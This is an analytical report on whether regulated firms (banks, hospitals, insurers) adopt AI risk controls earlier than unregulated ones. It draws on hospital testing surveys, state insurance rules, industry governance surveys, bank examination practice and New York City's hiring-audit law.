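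The hospital's own analysts then run the tool silently, recording its scores without showing them to clinicians. Local testing matters because patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and at least one widely used sepsis alert did much worse in outside testing than its developer had reported. Suppose the hospital discharges 5,000 patients during the trial and 750 of them return. If the tool flagged 1,200 patients, including 450 of those who returned, it identified 60% of readmissions, and about three in eight of the nurses' calls would go to someone who was going to return.

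An overall figure can hide unequal performance. Imagine that 600 of the returning patients spoke English and 150 did not, and that the tool flagged 384 of the English speakers (64%) and 66 of the others (44%). Patients who don't speak English would then be less likely to get a call when they need one, perhaps because their records contain less of the information the tool uses. The analysts can find this gap only by splitting the results by group. The hospital's clinical leaders are responsible for acting on it, and might lower the threshold for a call or reject the tool.

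Once the tool is in use, someone has to repeat these checks as patients and software change. Current certification rules require the developer to share that work, but the requirement ends after 28 December. If the FDA regulates a tool as a device, the manufacturer and the hospital must report deaths and serious injuries linked to it. There is no equivalent federal reporting system for a readmission score outside FDA review, so the hospital may be the only one monitoring it.

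Records of human decisions are useful in that monitoring, as a Medicare pilot has shown. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. This isn't an error rate, because the software may be designed to pass doubtful cases to people, but calculating it required a record of both decisions. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare officials sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

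### How many hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to find out how common local testing is. EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias* gives the sample as 2,425 acute care hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models. Among the hospitals with models, 92% used them to predict risks for inpatients and 79% to identify outpatients who might need follow-up.

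Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of hospitals that used models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. That is about 40% and 29% of all hospitals. These figures come from hospitals' own answers to a questionnaire, and one careful study of a single model could count the same as continuous testing of twenty.

Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Rural hospitals were less likely to use models at all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Poorer hospitals that buy a tool therefore often depend on its vendor's testing, and will probably lose the most from the end of the model card.

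The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong and colleagues suggested why a hospital might skip thorough testing: cost, lack of technical skill, underestimating the harm, no financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it. The last reason fits the view that firms build controls because examiners will ask about them. The difference between rich and poor hospitals shows that money also matters, since the federal rules were much the same for both.

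Newer figures show that use is still growing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey series, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals also had generative AI built into their health records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hospitals and others in the sector have since asked the government for help evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

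### State rules for insurers

States regulate most insurance in the US, and their chief regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC can't bind insurers itself, so it writes model texts for states to adopt. It issued its model bulletin on AI in December 2023. By April 2026 about 24 states had adopted it, according to Containment AI (2026), a software vendor.

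According to the bulletin, existing laws against unfair practices and unfair discrimination apply to decisions made with AI. The bulletin tells insurers to maintain a written AI program, with senior managers accountable for it to the board. The program should cover how the insurer lists its models, tests them for errors and bias, and checks whether they deteriorate over time. It should also cover vendors, whose contracts should let the insurer audit them where appropriate. Much of this resembles bank model risk management, but insurers are supposed to match their controls to the possible harm to consumers, whereas the bank guidance is mainly about losses to the bank.

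Colorado has gone further with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, or models that use it, in ways that discriminate unfairly. Regulations have required life insurers to document their governance and testing since 2023, and the state extended these duties to car and health insurers in 2025.

A draft Colorado regulation from 2023 described how life insurers might do the testing. Insurers don't normally record applicants' race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses, then compare approval rates between groups after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant difference of five percentage points or more, they would run further tests to find out which data caused it.

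In July 2024, New York's financial regulator published a circular letter on insurers' use of AI in underwriting and pricing. The regulator expects an insurer to check whether a model has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer has to look for a legitimate reason, and change or drop the model if there is none. If there is one, the insurer should still search for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same business need. Under the letter, an insurer also can't excuse a vague explanation to a rejected customer by saying that the vendor's model is secret.

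New York lists several statistical measures without setting a pass mark, and the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose that, after adjustment, an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants. The difference is six percentage points, enough to trigger further testing under Colorado's draft if it is statistically significant. Dividing 84 by 90 gives a ratio of 0.93, which would pass the "four-fifths" test, a rule of thumb from employment law that treats ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign.

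### What an insurer must show an examiner

Regulators need to know what to ask about an insurer's written program, so the NAIC developed a set of questionnaires called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, but states don't have to use it. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, described the tool as a way to learn what companies are doing and "what controls are in place" (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*).

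A home insurer might use a model to judge the condition of roofs from aerial photographs. An examiner using the tool would first ask how many AI systems the company has, what it uses them for and how many affect consumers. The examiner would then ask about governance, and the insurer would produce its written program and explain who approved the roof model, who monitors it and what the board hears about it.

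If the examiner considers the model high-risk, the insurer has to answer more specific questions about what the model does, who built it, when someone last tested it and whether an employee reviews its results before the company cancels a policy. A final questionnaire covers the data, including where the photographs came from. If a vendor supplied the model, the insurer may need the vendor's test results, which will be hard to get without a contractual right to them. An examiner who isn't satisfied can ask for more under the state's ordinary powers. The examiner mostly receives descriptions and documents from the questionnaires, though, and doesn't rerun the model.

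An insurer's state may require it to take part in the pilot, and states rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, according to Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that Ommen expected only ten companies to take part and that industry groups criticised the project heavily. By August 2026 the regulators had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, as NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records. They planned to revise it in the autumn and consider it for adoption in November. If adopted, it would be available to every state's insurance department, for use in regular examinations or on its own, according to Monitaur's *NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot*.

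### What insurers report about themselves

The NAIC has also surveyed insurers, one line of business at a time. In its 2022 report on car insurers, 88% of 193 companies said they used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. In 2023, the figures were 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers. In the health survey, published in 2025, 84% of 93 companies said they already used AI. The earlier figures also include companies that were only planning to use AI or exploring it, so health insurers were probably further ahead than the percentages suggest.

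About nine in ten of the health insurers also reported having governance principles based on the NAIC's own. State regulators ran these surveys under their examination powers, so companies couldn't ignore them as easily as a consultant's questionnaire. But the companies were describing their governance to the officials who supervise them, and a set of principles is the easiest thing to report. The surveys included no unregulated firms, so they can't show whether insurers are ahead of anyone else.

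### Who tests the model, and who checks the tester

| Sector | Who tests | Who checks inside the organisation | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Validators who did not build the model | Internal audit | Federal and state bank examiners |
| Hospitals | The vendor, and some hospitals on their own data | An AI committee, where there is one | The FDA, for devices and mainly before sale |
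| Insurers | The insurer or its vendor | Senior managers and internal audit | State examiners, where they choose to ask |

Banks have the most complete system of outside review, although examiners look at only a sample of models and may never see a particular one. State insurance examiners have comparable access to internal records, but they normally do a full financial examination only about once every five years, and most are new to AI. Many inspectors check hospitals for hygiene, staffing and patient safety, but none routinely asks to see how a hospital tested its readmission score.

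If examiners are the main cause of early controls, independent testing should be most common at banks, less common at insurers, and least common at hospitals. Testing should also improve faster at insurers in the twelve pilot states than at other insurers, although many insurers operate nationally and would probably change their procedures everywhere at once.

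## Whether regulated firms are ahead: the survey evidence

Banks have more outside review of their models than hospitals or insurers, but that comparison leaves out firms that no sector supervisor inspects. Several surveys since 2024 cover both supervised and unsupervised firms. They group firms by industry rather than by supervision, so the best available comparison is usually between financial services and all industries combined.

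### What a typical large company has in place

Large companies outside the supervised sectors probably have a written AI policy and do some testing during development. They are much less likely to have a routine for monitoring systems after launch or for deciding what to do when something goes wrong.

The most detailed figures come from a survey published in May 2026 by the AAA-ICDR Institute, the research arm of the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitration and mediation. *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) covers 500 senior legal and executive leaders at US and Canadian organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Its sectors include finance and healthcare as well as technology, energy, manufacturing, professional services and legal services, so the overall figures only approximate what unregulated adopters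 do.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap*, 87% of the organisations surveyed had formal AI principles or policies, and 72% applied their governance during development and testing. Only 37% applied it when deciding whether a system was ready to launch, and 44% when monitoring it afterwards. A third had a clear process for escalating problems with AI systems, while 42% handled incidents informally, case by case. 22% of respondents thought their governance was effective in practice.

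So the retailer from the first section probably has a written rule on what its customer assistant may do, and its developers have tested the assistant. But if the assistant starts promising refunds that the retailer doesn't offer, the retailer may have no agreed way to decide who can take it offline.

Other surveys produce lower figures, partly because their questions differ. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarises a Conference Board survey of 130 executives at large companies, in which 63% reported formal AI principles. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that only a third of companies had responsible controls for their current AI models, although nearly three-quarters had built AI into initiatives across the business. The AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance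 program* describes a survey of risk and audit staff by AuditBoard, a software company, in which about a quarter reported a fully implemented governance programme.

The Thomson Reuters Institute's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* reports that 38% of US companies had published an AI policy. The figure comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation research that looked at what companies disclose instead of asking executives. It doesn't contradict the 87%, since a company can have a policy without publishing it, but outsiders can at least confirm that a published policy exists.

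People who work on AI systems describe a similar pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of these practitioners. Toolkits, guidelines and documentation had become more common, but staff often lacked the training and support to use them, and the tools fitted particular products poorly. Most of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, so they are better for explaining how policies fail to reach products than for measuring how often this happens. According to the IAPP's *Responsible AI Management Report*, the pattern already existed in early 2023. Risk assessments, management structures and written principles were the most common parts of company programmes, while firms less often measured how well those programmes performed.

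### Financial services against all industries

The American Arbitration Association also published separate results for banks, insurers and other financial firms in *AI Governance in Financial Services*, the source of the table's figures.

| Share of respondents reporting | Financial services | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| Formal AI principles or policies | 96% | 87% |
| A comprehensive, actively enforced framework | 31% | 20% |
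| Formal checks on suppliers | 79% | 67% |
| Principles turned into specific technical controls | 53% | 63% |
| High confidence in producing complete, auditable evidence | 21% | 22% |

Financial firms were ahead on policies, enforcement and supplier checks. They were also more confident in how they classify and approve risks (66% against 52%), and more of them reviewed AI systems when buying, changing or retraining them. Banks already did most of these things for older models. A bank with a form for assessing credit score vendors can adapt it for chatbot vendors.

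Despite their lead, financial firms were ten points behind on technical controls. The gap is wider if we assume that only firms with principles had such controls, since that would mean 55% of financial firms with principles had turned them into controls, compared with 72% of all firms with principles. Financial firms were no more confident than others about producing evidence for an auditor or a court. Half of them said their audits and documentation needed more work, compared with 35% overall.

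A survey by Alteryx, a software company, also suggests that financial firms are ahead on written policy. The Accountant reports that 86% of the financial firms surveyed had policies on AI security, ethics and governance, 11% above the average for all sectors.

### Whether the gaps could be chance

The association's article gives no sample size for financial services, so the reliability of these gaps has to be estimated. If 100 of the 500 respondents worked in finance, the standard error of the 53% figure would be:

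√(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

The standard error is five percentage points, so a ten-point gap would be about two standard errors, roughly where statisticians stop attributing a difference to chance.

The 63% includes the financial firms themselves, so a more careful test compares finance with the other industries. If 100 respondents were from finance, the figure for everyone else would be 65.5%, a gap of 12.5 points. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. But if the seven listed sectors were equally represented, only about 71 respondents would be from finance. The gap would then be 11.7 points, and chance would produce one that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

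With 71 respondents, the leads on policies, enforced frameworks and supplier checks would all still pass that threshold. So the survey is somewhat better evidence that financial firms are ahead on paperwork and process than that they are behind on technical controls. These calculations also assume a random sample of firms, but the survey covered only executives who were willing to take part.

How much AI a firm uses makes a much bigger difference than its sector. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Building AI Governance Discipline Before You Need It*, 94% of organisations that used AI extensively had turned their principles into technical controls, compared with 62% of moderate users and 29% of limited users. In the same groups, 60%, 5% and 1% respectively reported an actively enforced framework. If financial firms used less AI than others, that could explain why fewer of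 them had technical controls.

The level of AI use can't explain the rest of financial firms' results, however. If they behaved like other firms with the same level of AI use, about half would have to be extensive users for 31% to have an enforced framework. More than 60% should then have technical controls, but only 53% did. Either financial firms really combine strong frameworks with weaker technical controls, or their executives answer the question about technical controls differently.

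### The 2024 survey and the meaning of "regulatory exposure"

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey by Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture of senior executives at 1,000 companies, conducted in February and March 2024. The survey is often relevant to this debate because it covered many industries and scored policies separately from safeguards, but it is now mainly of historical interest because few companies were using AI agents at the time.

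Healthcare, life sciences, and communications, media and technology scored highly, while natural resources and utilities scored low. Reuel and colleagues thought that regulation and technological innovation probably explained the leaders' scores, but they didn't test this. The ranking only partly fits a regulatory explanation, because most technology companies have no supervisor inspecting their AI, whereas electricity and water utilities are among the most closely regulated businesses in many countries.

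The survey also found that companies with more "regulatory exposure" had lower scores. A one-unit rise in exposure went with a fall of about two points out of 100, both for organisational measures such as policies and training and for operational ones such as bias tests and safeguards against attack. Exposure was based on whether executives expected AI-specific rules or legal liability, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of supervision. A retailer preparing for the European Union's AI Act could count as highly exposed, while a bank with examiners on site could count as less exposed if its executives expected no new AI law. Executives who follow the law closely may also know more about what their companies lack, which could help explain the lower scores.

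The survey's best-known contrast is that 9% of companies reached the top level on organisational measures but only 0.8% did on operational ones. No company reached it on both. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. On the organisational questions, a company that was still introducing a process could earn half marks. On the operational questions, a company earned 100 points for a safeguard it required for all relevant systems and zero otherwise, so a company halfway through introducing every safeguard would score zero. The average operational score of around 35 still suggests that most companies had many safeguards missing or unfinished, but the ratio of 9 to 0.8 overstates how far practice was behind policy.

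In the same survey, 88% of respondents believed that the developers of general-purpose models, rather than the companies using them, were responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. US bank regulators, by contrast, had long expected banks to check vendors' models themselves. Companies that expect their suppliers to deal with the risks have less reason to build their own controls, which may partly explain why adopters' technical controls are weak.

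### What the 2026 surveys add

McKinsey, a consultancy, surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored their management of AI risk on a four-level scale. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) ranks technology, media and telecommunications companies highest, together with financial services, and attributes this to stronger risk management and data systems. The high scores of technology companies, which aren't supervised as banks are, suggest that good controls don't require supervision. These companies build much of their own AI and employ many of the people who understand it, so their expertise may partly substitute for examiners.

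Money and clear responsibility are plausible explanations too. Organisations that spent at least $25 million on responsible AI scored significantly higher in McKinsey's survey. Organisations that made a specific AI governance role, or internal audit and ethics teams, responsible for it averaged 2.6, while those with nobody clearly accountable averaged 1.8. Large banks have big budgets and are used to naming a responsible manager, so they would probably score well on both counts even if supervisors had shown no interest in AI.

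McKinsey's results differ from those of the other surveys on which controls lag. Only about 30% of organisations reached the third level for strategy, governance or control of AI agents, and McKinsey concluded that oversight was improving more slowly than technical and risk-management abilities. By contrast, Reuel and colleagues had found organisational measures ahead of operational ones, as did the arbitration survey among financial firms. The disagreement may come from different definitions, since a company with good data systems might score well on McKinsey's "data and technology" scale without having restricted what its AI can do. McKinsey also found that, in almost every category, companies were actively reducing fewer risks than they considered relevant.

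Banks look weaker in a survey that the accounting firm Grant Thornton ran in February and March 2026. They were the most likely of all the industries covered to say that their AI controls were untested. According to Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), 62% of bank executives said their boards had set AI policies or expectations, but only 18% were sure their bank could pass an independent audit of its AI controls. Only 50 of the survey's 950 respondents worked at banks, so the 18% represents nine people. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 10% to 31%.

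Other surveys show large gaps in banks' AI governance but don't compare banks with other industries. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) surveyed 135 senior leaders at large banks about 41 features of AI governance. Deloitte rated 13% of the banks "optimised" and 10% "ad hoc". Banks tended to do better on principles and policies than on organisation and staff skills. Only 44% monitored the risks of AI agents throughout their use, and 72% had fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register.

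That last figure is surprising because US regulators expected banks to keep a full model inventory from 2011. Many AI tools may fall outside a bank's definition of a model, and many of the banks were outside the United States, but a bank can't validate or monitor a system it doesn't know it has. The arbitration survey found that financial firms were more likely than average to keep an inventory of their AI uses, so a bank's incomplete register may be better than what most companies have.

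Many firms elsewhere in finance also lack formal testing. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (November 2026) reported that most firms had people review AI outputs, but only 38% had a formal programme for testing AI. Human review can catch individual bad answers but may not reveal that the system gives them to one group of customers more often than another.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covers 628 organisations, including 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks. Among fintechs, 47% had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. Fintechs were also more likely to be at least piloting AI agents, at 57% compared with 45%. The slower pace at traditional institutions may reflect caution, but it could just as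 easily come from old computer systems or from poor data, which 49% of them reported as a problem.

Financial firms and their regulators also disagreed in the Cambridge survey about who should be responsible for AI. The most common view among regulators, held by 38%, was that the regulated firm using a model should bear primary responsibility for it. Only 18% of firms agreed, despite their long experience of supervision, and 35% preferred to decide case by case.

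### Why the answers may mislead

All these surveys except the Thomson Reuters analysis rely on what people said about their own organisations. Executives may describe a policy as "enforced" because they approved it, without knowing whether anyone follows it. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents tend to give answers that reflect well on them, and that companies willing to take part may differ from those that refuse. Their survey also sought companies that had identified AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years, which left out some of the least concerned companies.

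The choice of respondents can also change the result. Grant Thornton surveyed finance, technology and operations executives and people who report to the top team, but didn't list chief risk officers, who often know most about a bank's controls. The arbitration association's respondents included legal leaders, but its survey found that legal and compliance staff took part in AI governance at only 35% of organisations, so some respondents may have been describing work they rarely saw.

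Many of the sponsors sell help with the problems they report. Grant Thornton's article ends with an offer of the firm's services, and ACA Group's *2025 AI Benchmarking Report* (2025) drew its 244 responses from the consultancy's clients and from members of a compliance association. Deloitte's claims about the benefits are hard to believe. It estimates that a bank with a governance score ten points higher would have revenue growth about ten percentage points higher, which would double the growth of the average bank in its survey. Well-run banks probably have both better governance and faster growth, and a statistical model with a few controls can't easily separate the effect of governance from the effect of being well run.

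A sponsor's interest in finding problems probably affects how bad the results look overall more than how industries compare. A consultancy can sell to both retailers and banks, so it gains little from making one look worse than the other. The comparison is more vulnerable to differences in how strictly respondents in each industry judge themselves.

Someone who has worked with bank validators may call a control "tested" only if an independent team tried to make it fail and kept a record, while a manager at a retailer may call it tested after the developers have tried it a few times. This difference in standards could account for the whole ten-point gap on technical controls in the arbitration survey. If 63% of financial firms had such controls, the same share as other firms, but one in six of those thought theirs too weak to count, the reported figure would be about 53%. Grant Thornton's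 result on untested controls could have the same cause.

Strict self-assessment doesn't fit all the results, though. Whether a framework is "actively enforced" is also a matter of judgement, and financial firms were more likely than others to say theirs was. For the explanation to hold, they would have to judge their technical controls strictly and their enforcement leniently. That is possible, because banks have a detailed standard for testing models and a vaguer one for enforcing policies, but the surveys can't confirm it. Researchers could check by asking every respondent to rate the same imaginary company's controls. If bankers gave lower ratings than retailers did, their ratings of their own firms would need adjusting upwards.

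These surveys mostly leave out small firms. Reuel and colleagues excluded companies with less than about $500 million in revenue, and 70% of the organisations in the arbitration survey had at least $1 billion. Large companies have lawyers, auditors and security teams even when they are unregulated. A small retailer lacks these, but regulators still examine small banks. The difference between regulated and unregulated adopters could therefore be wider among small firms, although none of these surveys measured it.

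### Which meaning of "earlier" holds up

The surveys support the claim that regulated firms' AI risk controls are more complete than other firms' at the same date, but only for policies and processes, and mainly in finance. Financial firms are more likely to have written principles, supplier checks and a way to classify risks. There is no sign that more of them have technical controls or evidence that their controls work. The evidence for healthcare is weaker. The sector did well in the 2024 survey, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (2025) reports that only 17% of health systems had a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy.

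The surveys don't show whether regulated firms adopted controls at an earlier date, because they record what firms have now and not when they introduced it. The case that banks started first depends on regulators' documents from 1997 to 2011, and applies to credit scores and similar models. A bank that began validating its credit models in 2000 may have written its first rules for chatbots at the same time as a retailer.

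The surveys also don't show that regulated firms adopt controls earlier relative to deployment. Financial firms pay more attention to purchases and major changes, which is encouraging because a review at those points can still stop a system from reaching customers. Banks' model inventories could show whether the review came before deployment, but Deloitte found that many banks' central registers are missing most of their AI uses, and the dates for those systems may not exist.

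## The view that examiners cause early adoption

Financial firms are ahead on policies and supplier checks in the surveys, but the surveys don't show why. One possible reason is that banks expect an examiner to review their decisions. A bank that launches a customer assistant without an independent review may have to explain that decision to an official within a year or so, while a retailer that does the same may never have to explain it to anyone.

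### What an examiner can do

US law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months if a bank is small and in good condition. The largest banks have examiners assigned to them all year. Examiners usually send a list of the records they want before they arrive. The list might include the bank's model inventory, recent validation reports and the minutes of the committee that approved a model's launch. A bank that never validated its assistant will see from the list that it has no validation report to provide.

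If the examiner considers the gap serious, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention". The board then has to commit the bank to a remedy and a deadline, and examiners later check whether the bank met them. A bank that ignores the problem risks a lower supervisory rating, which can raise the price of its deposit insurance and delay a merger. The regulator can eventually issue a formal order through its own administrative procedure without suing the bank first, though the bank can challenge the order in court.

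An examiner can object to a missing test before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit normally starts with someone who has suffered a loss. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of how financial regulators oversee AI, describes a credit union that used an AI program to approve loans instantly without checking applicants' incomes. Its regulator sent a letter criticising weak governance, reporting and risk controls, which an examiner can do before any borrower defaults.

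Examinations are also confidential, so a bank can show an examiner a bad test result without showing it to customers or plaintiffs' lawyers. And examiners can give the bank's own reviewers more influence. A validator who wants to delay a popular product has little power over the executive whose bonus depends on it, but has more if both know that an examiner may read the file.

### Why a bank would act before anything goes wrong

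The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The same reasoning works for a bank deciding whether to review its assistant. Suppose an independent review costs $200,000, and the bank sees a 2% chance that an unreviewed assistant will fail in a way that costs it $5 million. The expected loss is:

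2% × $5 million = $100,000

Even if the review would certainly prevent the failure, it costs twice as much as it saves, so a bank that considers only its own losses will skip it. Now suppose there is also a 40% chance that an examiner will notice the missing review, and that putting it right under a deadline would cost $300,000. Skipping the review now has an expected cost of:

$100,000 + 40% × $300,000 = $220,000

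The review is now cheaper than skipping it, although no customer has been harmed and no examiner has visited yet. But if the bank puts the chance of discovery below one in three, skipping the review is cheaper again.

The calculation gives the bank a reason to finish the review before the examiner comes, but not necessarily before the launch. A bank that launches in February and expects an examination in November could do the review in October. Examiners can discourage this by comparing launch dates with validation dates, if the inventory records both. Otherwise, examinations may lead banks to add controls only after launch, though still before any harm occurs.

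### What inspections achieve in other fields

Some of the best evidence that inspections change what firms do comes from workplace safety. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces in dangerous industries that California had chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that inspectors hadn't visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. But faults in a language model are harder to spot than physical hazards such as a missing guard on a saw.

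More inspection doesn't always improve compliance much. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with a regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat that doubled its inspections of some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly better. The researchers thought this was partly because inspectors using their own judgment were better at finding the worst polluters. Bank examiners also choose which models to look at, so their effect probably depends on how well they choose.

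Bank supervision differs from both examples because examiners largely check a bank against procedures the bank wrote itself. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this approach "management-based regulation" in 2003. They argued that it suits problems where firms differ too much for one detailed rule and the regulator can't easily measure the result. Models fit that description well, since every bank uses different ones and an outsider can't readily measure how much risk each adds.

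Lori Bennear studied US state laws that required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Factories in those states cut their releases more than factories elsewhere did. Several of the laws didn't require factories to carry out their plans, so some of the improvement may have come from making managers study their own processes. If the same is true of banks, writing a model inventory might help even when no examiner asks for it.

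### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a demanding rule with little inspection. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion have needed a yearly independent audit of the tool for racial and gender bias. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

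In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have been breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, which satisfies the law without an audit.

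Even so, a covered employer had little financial reason to comply. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is $547,500. If an employer saw a 1% chance of paying it, the expected cost would be $5,475, probably less than the price of an audit. Publishing an audit also carries a risk, because a bad result could help a rejected candidate sue. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

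The published results fit that account. The audits reported 386 ratios comparing groups' selection rates or scores, and only nine fell below 0.8, the warning threshold in the four-fifths test. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fall below it. Employers may be withholding bad results, although *Null Compliance* doesn't prove this. A bank examiner could ask to see the unpublished audits.

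Later reviews found more audits but little sign of inspection. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits that had appeared by early November 2024, though they had great difficulty finding them. Mayuga (2025), then commissioner of the agency that enforces the law, told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency had received few complaints, and she described its approach as "education-first".

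The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Rejected candidates rarely know how an employer used a score, and those who tried to complain might not have reached the agency. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The agency had neither followed its own investigation workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

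The agency accepted most of the state auditors' recommendations but declined to look for possible breaches that nobody had complained about. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers AI audits, describe this reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The state auditors say the law allows proactive enforcement, whereas *Null Compliance* describes an agency that has to wait for complaints.

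An independent audit isn't a full substitute for an examiner either, because the employer chooses and pays the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

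New York's experience therefore gives limited support to the view that a rule achieves little without inspection. The Cornell students searched about four months after the law took effect, and their sample leaned towards employers that hire graduates for professional jobs. Many of those employers may not have used the tools, and others may have tested them privately. Fear of lawsuits could also explain most of the missing audits, and inspectors wouldn't remove that fear as long as the results had to be public.

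A better test may be starting, because the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. If many more employers publish audits while the text of the hiring law is unchanged, enforcement will be the most likely cause. But much of Levine's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions, and in August the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still treated tougher enforcement of the hiring law as a possibility.

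Connecticut will offer a different comparison starting in October 2027, when employers there must tell candidates about such tools but won't need a bias audit. Courts may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case. If Connecticut employers test as much as New York's, fear of losing in court is probably a stronger motive than the audit rule.

### Banks and credit unions

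Banks and credit unions both take deposits, make loans, and have federal examiners. But the credit unions' regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), has fewer ways to oversee AI. In May 2025 GAO reported that the NCUA's model-risk guidance covered only models of interest-rate risk, and that the agency had last updated it in 2016. By then, credit unions were also using models to approve loans and detect fraud. NCUA examiners may use the bank regulators' guidance as a source of good practice but don't have to follow it.

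The NCUA also has no power to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, whereas bank regulators can examine many of the services that suppliers perform for banks. This matters more for credit unions because they usually can't afford to build AI systems themselves. In 2015, GAO first asked Congress to consider granting the power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. The NCUA does refer credit unions to other agencies' publications on AI, including a Treasury report that covers suppliers.

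GAO's enforcement figures show the same pattern. Since fiscal year 2020, the OCC had issued 17 matters requiring attention related to AI, while the NCUA had issued one comparable finding and the letter about instant loans. The NCUA oversees roughly four times as many institutions as the OCC, so the difference per institution is even larger.

However, a count of findings reflects what examiners did and is a poor measure of the controls firms had. Credit unions might have fewer findings because examiners looked less closely or because the credit unions used less AI. Size could also explain the difference, since all US credit unions together hold less in assets than JPMorgan Chase. A small credit union that buys one loan-approval program from a vendor has fewer models to get wrong, and may have nobody on staff who could validate them.

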